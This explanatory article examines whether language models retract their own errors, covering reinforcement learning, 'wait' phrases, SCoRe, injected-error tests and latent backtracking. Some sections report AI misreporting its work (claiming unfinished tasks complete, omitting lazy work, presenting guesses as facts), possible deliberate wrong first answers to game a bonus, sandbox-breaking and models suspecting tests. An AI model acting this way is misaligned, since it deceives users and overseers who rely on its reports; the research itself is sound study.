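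Training on this group makes "Wait, that's 9685" more probable after the false factorisation and makes a defence less probable. It also makes the false factorisation itself less probable. That error appears in four failed attempts as well as the successful one, so its advantages add up to 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.58. Because the model makes the error less often but retracts it more often when it does, the total number of retractions could go up or down.

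The method credits words that precede a right answer whether or not they helped produce it. If a model writes "Wait, let me check" after a correct step and then reaches the right answer, those words become more probable even though they achieved nothing. The method also penalizes a retraction that leads to another wrong answer, even if the retraction was honest. It therefore encourages retractions that accompany right answers, which is not quite the same as encouraging a model to admit its errors.

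### Training can't reward what a model never does

If all eight attempts defend the false factorisation, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. Even if some attempts are right, training can't directly strengthen a retraction that appears in none of them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce when a model hasn't been exposed to a style of reasoning.

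Reinforcement learning can amplify even rare retractions if there are many attempts. R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million over the whole run. If a base model retracted an error in one of every 1,000 attempts, about 40% of the steps would include at least one retraction, and the whole run would include more than 5,000. If the rate were one in ten billion, the run would almost certainly include none. DeepSeek also drew the attempts at a temperature of 1, which gives unlikely phrases a chance to appear. So if edited text made retractions rare without eliminating them, reinforcement learning could make them common.

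Self-correction could also develop in stages. Training might first reward "let me check this", which is more common in edited text than a retraction. The extra checks might then expose errors and lead to retractions that the original model would hardly ever have written. The gradual appearance of "wait" in R1-Zero is compatible with this, although nobody has traced these stages in that model.

### Two models, one training method

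Gandhi and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number puzzle Countdown for 250 steps, using the same procedure and four attempts per puzzle. Both models did badly at first. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and to solve more puzzles. By the end of training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

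Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already backtracked, checked its work, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of these habits than the small one but still did little backtracking, so size alone apparently doesn't produce it.

This could have been a coincidence, since the two models differ in many ways. So before the reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that demonstrated backtracking, alone or with other habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. It did equally well when every example solution ended in a wrong answer, so it can't simply have learned the answers from Claude.

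They also tested whether Llama just needed practice at writing longer answers. In one control, the examples had no reasoning, and in the other, they had meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning. With either set, Llama reached only about 30% to 35%. The real examples must have taught it something useful about how to search. But all the sets that helped included backtracking, so we don't know whether another habit would have worked on its own.

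When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and checking but reduced the other two. One would expect this if the reward favours whatever helps with the task, since a Countdown player often has to try a combination and abandon it.

In the experiment most relevant to edited text, Gandhi and colleagues selected ordinary mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, reasoning and answers. They made a control set from pages with little sign of the habits, rewritten in the same way. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama matched Qwen's improvement under reinforcement learning, but it improved little after further pretraining on the control set.

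That is strong evidence that a small change in the text a model reads can determine what it later learns from rewards. The same model rewrote both sets, so the rewriting alone can't explain the difference, though the selected pages may also have covered different mathematics. The result supports part of the edited-text hypothesis, because a model trained on text with more visible changes of course learned to change course. But it concerns only one game and one small model. Abandoning a sum is also easier than retracting a false belief, because the player can see that the sum missed the target.

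### Why imitation failed and ordinary rewards weren't enough

Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemini models on examples of correction didn't teach them to correct their own new errors well. Reinforcement learning should avoid this problem because it always trains the model on the errors it currently makes. Kumar and colleagues again had the model answer each question twice, with a review in between, and at first rewarded only the second answer.

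Both answers became more accurate, but the second was hardly better than the first. The model had learned to answer well the first time and then keep that answer. Kumar and colleagues explain that this strategy can earn as much reward on the training questions as learning to correct errors. The reward therefore doesn't determine which of the two the model learns.

Their solution, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards a correct second answer while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, errors included. This gives the model plenty to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

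bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

Here α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one adds a bonus of 2, and the reverse subtracts 2. If a model could collect the sum of these rewards, it might gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. First answers were 60.0% accurate both with and without the bonus, so that doesn't seem to have happened.

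The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a programming test. All figures are percentages of problems.

| Model | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Mathematics, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
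| Programming, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Programming, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

On mathematics, a second look lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. Because the trained model had fewer errors to fix, the share of its errors that it fixed rose somewhat more, from just under 10% to 14.5%. In programming, the trained model fixed far more errors, and the number of HumanEval's 164 problems that it corrected rose from about 13 to 25.

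Kumar and colleagues trained a model by rewarding only a single answer, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Its first answers were right 61.8% of the time, but after it reviewed them, accuracy fell to 59.4%. So the reward alone didn't produce useful self-correction in that model.

R1-Zero's training also rewarded only the final answer, with no bonus for improvement. It still encouraged reflection, probably in part because the model could make a mistake and recover within a single answer of many thousands of tokens. On hard problems, it would rarely have been able to write a flawless solution on the first try, so it couldn't rely on that strategy. This explanation is only an inference from the two sets of experiments, which differed in their models, tasks and scale.

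### When the model can do it in English

A model can have an ability that its attempts don't show. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this by comparing English with Korean. When told to correct a faulty solution to a math problem, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 68% of the time in English and 35% in Korean. Qwen2.5-7B did so 73% of the time in English and 39% in Korean.

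The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning in Korean, rewarding right answers. To test for self-correction, they gave each trained model 100 problems that it had originally got wrong, along with its wrong solutions. Llama corrected itself in 4% to 6% of cases and Qwen2.5 in 7% to 10%. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, did so in 2% of cases on the easier problems and 29% on the harder ones.

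In a second version of the experiment, Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned about 100 of the neurons that respond to Korean. The training examples were self-corrections that began in English, moved to a mix of the two languages and ended in Korean. After the same reinforcement learning, the rates rose to between 53% and 71%, except that Qwen3-8B's rate on the easier problems rose only from 2% to 4%. The researchers suggest that this model could already solve most of those problems without correction.

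These results fit the argument that reinforcement learning needs some existing self-correction to reinforce. They also make it less likely that rewards will automatically bring out whatever a network can do, since both Llama and Qwen2.5 could correct faulty solutions fairly well in English, but training in Korean made little use of that ability. The results don't show how much the rewards added, because the examples themselves demonstrated self-correction and Kim and colleagues don't report the same measure after fine-tuning alone.

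### Does the training create the skill or make it more frequent?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. Much of the evidence on self-correction comes from models' use of the word "wait".

Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that didn't use the word "wait". Accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of the 18 cases, the model still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% but used the word only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. It also didn't switch to "hmm", "hold on" or the other phrases the researchers looked for.

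Training often made the word much more common when the base model already used it. In Olmo 3, whose midtraining had included reasoning traces, reinforcement learning raised the rate from about 5 to 13 uses per 1,000 tokens. But a different training recipe on the same base model did not raise it.

Reinforcement learning can even eliminate the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait", after which the model wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word never appeared in about three million tokens of output, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The effect persisted when they allowed much longer answers. Since the solutions used for fine-tuning were already correct, reinforcement learning may have removed a stylistic habit rather than a useful habit of correction.

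All this is good evidence that reinforcement learning rarely introduces the word "wait", but weaker evidence that it rarely introduces self-correction, because a model can change course without writing the word, as Qwen came to do in Countdown.

The exception among the 18 started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which used "wait" once in about 434,000 tokens. After training, it used the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model's training data already contained such phrases, because Qwen3's pretraining included synthetic data and may have included reasoning traces.

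*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also applied reinforcement learning to the same base model and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The model's average use of "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 times per answer. Answers doubled in length, so the rate per token rose roughly tenfold. However, a different training run on Qwen3-4B-Base, also in Kou and colleagues' collection, left the rate almost unchanged. The effect therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the starting model.

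To find out which of the changes made their model more accurate, Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the base model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of tokens. The base model alone was right 10.0% of the time, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. These substitutions therefore accounted for about 90% of the improvement, although each one also changed what the base model wrote after it.

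Few of those choices were words like "Wait". In 38 successful answers that the researchers examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were opening words, pause words or the prefix "Re". "Wait" apparently helps only in the right places. Adding it by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under another rule, all 282 answers that received six or more extra "Waits" were wrong, although the trained model used nearly that many on average.

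The trained model usually began "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%. One possible explanation is that the model infers what kind of writer it is continuing, and "Alright" may be a sign of someone thinking aloud rather than presenting a finished solution. Zhang, Lu and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and adding "I" after "Alright" reduced the benefit.

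Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts, which suggests that training mainly makes existing solutions more frequent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found the same with 256 attempts per AIME problem, where the base model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once and the trained model solved 61.4%. Some of the base model's successes may have been lucky guesses, however, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

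ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argued the opposite. The researchers trained a model for much longer and found that it solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so while the result may show that training can extend a model's abilities, it doesn't show that training can create self-correction in a model that lacks it.

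Reinforcement learning seems to make a model better at judging when to reconsider. Kou and colleagues repeated their injected-error test on Olmo 3 after reinforcement learning. The share of faulty solutions after which it wrote "wait" within two sentences rose from 47.1% to 73.7%. After correct solutions, the share rose only from 19.9% to 25.4%. If training had just made the model write "wait" more often in any context, the two shares should have risen by more similar amounts. Because the errors were injected, though, the test doesn't show how well the model notices its own errors.

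Kou and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training judge 60 sentences from the same model. By their labels, the estimated share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one AI judge's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another AI judge agreed with the people. The sample is small, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about studies that use a model to count backtracking, including Gandhi and colleagues'.

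The evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning amplified retraction phrases models already used. It is more mixed on whether the skill of self-correction was also already there. Most models that lacked the phrases didn't acquire them from rewards. When a model already used them, training could make them more frequent and better timed. Good timing is arguably a new skill, even if the model could already produce the phrases and check a sum.

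### Other explanations for the timing

Training on checkable answers was not new in 2024, so something else must also have changed. Gandhi and colleagues note that earlier attempts stopped improving after a few rounds and found few ways to use longer reasoning.

One possible reason is that the models could write longer answers. A model that has to answer within a few hundred tokens has little room to make a mistake, notice it and start again. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write tens of thousands. Extra room alone isn't enough, since Llama gained nothing from examples padded with filler, and the models in Kou and colleagues' collection became much more accurate without writing "wait". A long limit probably makes self-correction possible, and rewards can then favour it. Self-correction may also make answers longer, because every abandoned attempt adds tokens.

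Another possible explanation is that reasoning models can make mistakes in private without being penalized. OpenAI hides o1's raw reasoning from users and says it can't train user preferences onto that reasoning, because it wants the reasoning to remain useful for monitoring. In the later stages of training R1, DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary. A retraction in the reasoning therefore couldn't lower that reward by looking careless, though DeepSeek did base the harmlessness reward on the whole text.

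This could explain why preference training didn't remove retractions from finished reasoning models, but not why retractions became more common in R1-Zero. That model had a separate space for reasoning from the first step, yet it hardly ever wrote "wait" there until thousands of steps later. Its training didn't use human preferences either. To separate the two effects, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same rewards for correct answers, and add a preference reward for the reasoning of only one.

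Better base models may also have mattered. A model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no reward, however often it backtracks. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve some AIME problems, and it sometimes reconsidered its work before any reinforcement learning. Its knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so any reasoning traces it had learned from were probably DeepSeek's own.

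Finally, most models that now write "wait" may have learned it by imitation rather than from rewards. Even R1, unlike R1-Zero, began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. Kou and colleagues looked at 14 models whose base versions didn't write "wait". After developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, 13 did, typically about 3.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning in a few models had produced a large supply of text with the false starts left in, and other models learned by imitating it. The edited-text hypothesis would predict that models can learn the phrases this way, but Kumar and colleagues' experiments suggest that imitation is a less reliable way to learn when they are needed.

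## Do today's reasoning models retract their errors?

Reasoning models routinely write "Wait", but the open models that researchers have examined usually go on to confirm what they have already written instead of retracting it. The most detailed counts come from models released in 2025 or earlier. It isn't clear how often the leading closed models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, retract an error, partly because outsiders have little access to their reasoning.

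### What follows the first answer

A reasoning model usually reaches an answer some time before it stops reasoning. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this later reasoning in *First Try Matters*, using 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight open models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-8B. Another language model marked each line where the reasoning produced a possible final answer, and people accepted 94% of the marks they checked. The researchers counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

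More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflections took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 98% includes checks of right first answers, which ought to confirm them, so it isn't the share of errors that the models left standing. A retraction rate would be the share of wrong first answers that the model later withdraws. For example, if a model were right 80% of the time at first and 83% of the time at the end, its reflections would have fixed a net 15% of its wrong answers. The count also starts at the first complete answer, so it leaves out corrections made on the way there, such as "13 × 745 is 9677. Wait, that's 9685." Those may be much more common.

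Still, a reflection that repeats a wrong answer also counts as confirmation, and it is the closest thing in this study to defending an error. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a second look would have been more useful. The checking may be partly a stylistic habit, or the models may have reached their first answer to hard problems too late to have much room left to check it.

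### When the reasoning starts badly

The models in *First Try Matters* made the errors themselves. Other researchers have controlled the error by placing it at the start of the reasoning.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took ordinary solutions to competition problems, cut each one off where the model first wrote "Alternatively", and made the model answer immediately. When that early answer was wrong, the full solution's accuracy was 40% lower on average. This is only a correlation. An early answer can be wrong because the model had not finished its first approach, in which case there was no error to retract.

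Their next experiment is better evidence. They took the solution a model writes after its reasoning, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. They then put this text at the start of a new chain of reasoning and added "Alternatively", a word that often introduces a different approach. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

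| Model | Working left correct | Answer in the working changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 |

The rest of the working was correct, so a model that redid the last step could have caught the change. The DeepSeek model wrote only about 1,100 tokens after the altered text, while Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,100. Qwen3-8B lost less accuracy than the DeepSeek model when the working was wrong but did worse when the working was right, so it apparently relied less on the text in both cases.

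The size of the effect depends greatly on the error. Liao and colleagues also tested eight models on a benchmark they built of flawed first steps, and the largest drop was 11.4%. A finished solution with one wrong number may be unusually hard to doubt because it looks like text that someone has already checked.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the two-stage test for snowballing. It used DeepSeek's distilled models, which had learned to reason by imitating R1. The researchers first showed the models a question and a passage of reasoning about a different question, and asked whether the passage addressed the question. The large models were almost always right. The researchers then put the same kind of passage at the start of the models' own reasoning, and accuracy fell steeply. The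 largest drop across all their tests was 92%.

A reasoning model can therefore recognise useless reasoning when asked about it and still continue it as its own, much as GPT-4 rejected 13 as a factor of 9677 in a new conversation. But the models often failed to recognise wrong solutions to the right question even when asked, so they may not have recovered from those because they didn't notice the errors.

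The researchers also read 60 answers by the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, to questions where they had inserted a short irrelevant opening. Half of the answers were right. In 16 of those 30, the model detected in its reasoning that it was working on the wrong problem. In nine, it worked out the right problem only in the response that followed the reasoning, and the other five were right by chance.

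In 29 of the 30 wrong answers, the model also stopped at least once to reconsider, but it only rechecked details within the wrong problem. Counting the word "Wait" would therefore be a poor way to measure whether the model had recovered.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the text was a wrong solution or a complete solution to a slightly different problem. Even then, accuracy was at most about half its normal level. Prompting the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

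These tests may make recovery look harder than it usually is. The wrong solutions came from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the published example ends with a boxed final answer, which is where reasoning normally stops. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that studying which unprompted mistakes models reconsider would be closer to everyday use. They chose inserted text because unprompted mistakes are hard to find and even to define.

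### A chat model that interrupts itself

Models without reasoning training sometimes retract errors. McKenzie and colleagues pushed models' internal activity towards unrelated topics and found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off and started again. In one case, they asked it how to calculate probabilities while pushing it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The new explanation was better but still included an irrelevant law from optics.

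Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and the new attempt was better than the original in about half of those cases, or 3.8% of all answers. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and 27B) restarted and improved in fewer than 1% of answers. Without the push, the models did not restart in any of 7,892 answers, but most of those answers were good, so there was little to correct.

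The researchers looked for the internal source of the restarts using a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features. They compared answers paired with their own questions to answers paired with other questions, and found 26 features that distinguished the two. These features were 4.4 times as active while Llama was off topic as in answers without a restart. The table shows the effect of switching those features off or changing the prompt. All figures are percentages of Llama 3.3 70B's answers.

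| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Push, with the 26 features switched off | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Push, with an instruction to stop if it went off topic | 31.7 | 14.8 |

Switching off random features that were similarly active did not reduce the number of recoveries. So the 26 features contribute to the restarts, but most restarts don't depend on them. About half of the 26 features were more active when the text was on topic.

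Another experiment makes it less likely that Llama was detecting the interference itself. The researchers took answers that Llama had started off-topic and then corrected, and gave it the off-topic openings as the start of its own reply, without the push. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with the push. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under the push. The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to prompt some restarts.

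McKenzie and colleagues suggest that correcting an answer may itself help the model stay on topic, beyond the effect of the relevant text it adds. While the model was being pushed off topic, text following a restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text following an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length. But they selected the restart episodes because the restart had improved the answer, which would raise the score whatever the cause.

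The restarts show that a chat model can retract its own text unprompted, but going off topic is easier to notice than stating something false. The model can check its answer against the question, which is still in the input, but nothing in the input contradicts a wrong date of birth.

The study also seems to conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues that larger models recovered less well from short irrelevant openings, but the two studies measured different things. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 times as high as the 70-billion-parameter one, which DeepSeek had built from the same Llama 3.3 70B. Those scores measured right answers, while McKenzie and colleagues counted only restarts that the model announced, so a small model that returned to the question without comment would score zero on their measure despite doing well on Yang's.

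### What developers report about the newest models

Anthropic checked whether its models were honest about their own work by using a classifier to flag training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, the classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes and 0.59% of those of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, on the same tasks. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

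In simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to claim that an unfinished task was complete. But it was about as likely as other recent models to leave bad or lazy work from earlier in the session out of its reports. Neither result directly measures retraction, because a report can accurately describe what the model did and still contain an error the model never noticed.

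Such rates also depend heavily on the test. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of an earlier system card, reports dishonest code summaries at rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet the classifier in the September card flagged only 0.46% of Sonnet 4.6's training episodes. Newer models were more honest on both tests, but neither rate shows how often a model misleads its users in general.

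Models also still have trouble noticing their errors. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions found that Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A model that skips a check gets no result that could lead it to retract its guess. The newest version, Mythos 5.2, still misjudges some of its own work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the finding that it tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing research.

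Outside researchers can't easily run the most informative tests on these models. Tsui's benchmark, for example, requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which Anthropic has generally not let outside users do since Opus 4.6. Anyone who runs open models, including the Chinese ones, can edit the text.

Tests by the developers have a different weakness, which is that the model may suspect it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. An obviously planted mistake might prompt it, and the model might then correct itself more readily than in ordinary use. This is an inference, because Anthropic's warning was about predicting the models' behaviour in general.

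### Does the reader see the retraction?

A reasoning model writes its reasoning, including any false starts, separately from its answer. Many services hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so a reader may not see a retraction that changed the answer. The visible text then resembles an article whose author deleted the mistakes before publishing.

Liao and colleagues found a sign of this when they compared each reasoning step with the final written solution, using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The first step was the most similar, and similarity declined over later steps, which is consistent with the solution leaving out detours. The measure can't identify corrections, though, so this doesn't show how many the solutions omitted.

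In the nine answers that recovered only after the reasoning had ended, the reasoning and the response were about different problems. A reader who saw only the response would have no reason to suspect this. Anthropic scores Claude for a broader kind of mismatch called unfaithful thinking, which is anything in the reasoning that would importantly surprise someone who had read only the response. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on it than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. The score doesn't separate hidden corrections from other surprises, such as hidden motives.

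As with deletion, leaving out a correction usually matters only if the reader has already seen the error. For instance, if someone has acted on a progress report that says "all tests pass", a later report that only describes the fix doesn't help them.

A model can also make new errors while writing its answer. Reasoning beforehand should make such errors rarer. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's developer account announced that "Thinking is always on" for Fable 5, so users can't request an answer without reasoning. Models that let users turn reasoning off can behave very differently with and without it, as Qwen3-32B did in Tsui's tests. But reasoning beforehand doesn't ensure that a model will retract an error it makes in the answer.

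A useful study would take an open model's solutions, find the errors it corrected in its reasoning, and check what the model wrote about them in its answer. It would separately count cases where the user had already seen the error, since only then does failing to mention the correction mislead the user.

### Changes of mind that leave no text

Some models can change their answers without writing any text, including hidden reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers many times before it produces a token. Huginn's developers trained it to stop after varying numbers of passes, so the researchers could see what answer it would have given after each pass.

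Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 30 passes per question. When asked how starfish are classified, its leading answer was first "fish" and later "echinoderm", which is correct. Cui and Ye counted a change of mind whenever one option led for at least three passes in a row and another option later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases.

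When Huginn switched answers, the option it dropped was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, and the new option was correct 52% of the time. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher when the model switched than when it did not, and conclude that revising makes it more accurate.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because the questions on which the model changed its answer may differ in kind from the rest. If 34% is a relative difference, accuracy without a change was about 39%, so the model often failed either way. The published breakdown of abandoned options covers only wrong ones, and their shares add up to 100%. Either Huginn never switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which seems unlikely, or the breakdown leaves those cases out. A fairer test would stop the model just before each change and count how many answers the later passes corrected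 and how many they made wrong.

These changes of mind are more like deletions than retractions, because the model never writes the option it drops. They could prevent some snowballing, since a wrong "No" that the model abandons internally never becomes part of its input, but they can't fix an error that is already in the text. Cui and Ye tested only one small model on short questions, and it is unknown to what extent larger models do the same.

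### When reasoning traces become training text

The text that models learn from is changing. Anthropic says that the training data for Fable 5.1 includes synthetic data generated by other models, but doesn't say how much of it is reasoning. Help Net Security describes Anthropic's concern about illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Olmo 3's frequent use of "wait" after midtraining suggests that reasoning traces can change even a base model's habits.

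Training on text with more visible retractions should make models more likely to write retractions, but it may not make them much better at correcting errors. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on reasoning traces that they had cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on traces with six answers were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

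The choice of traces probably contributed to that result. Each original trace reached the right answer more than six times and ended with it, so most of the added reflections must have been confirmations. A model trained on them would often see "Wait, let me check" followed by the same answer, so it could learn to write "Wait" without treating it as a sign of an error.

How developers filter traces may matter even more. Keeping only traces with a correct final answer has nearly the opposite effect to human editing. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong first answers and later corrects 150 of them. The filter discards the other 850, so a correction follows every wrong first answer that remains. The resulting training text would contain few wrong answers defended to the end. No one appears to have tested whether training on such text makes models retract more of their own errors. The experiments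 by Kumar and colleagues are a reason to doubt that it does, because the errors in the traces are another model's.

The public web may change in the other direction. People who post a chatbot's reply usually post only the answer, which contains none of the model's false starts, and when a service hides the reasoning, they can't copy anything else. If so, reasoning models will add more clean text to the web, while most of the new retractions will be in data that developers generate themselves or take from open models. Counting retractions in web pages from before and after 2024 could test this prediction.
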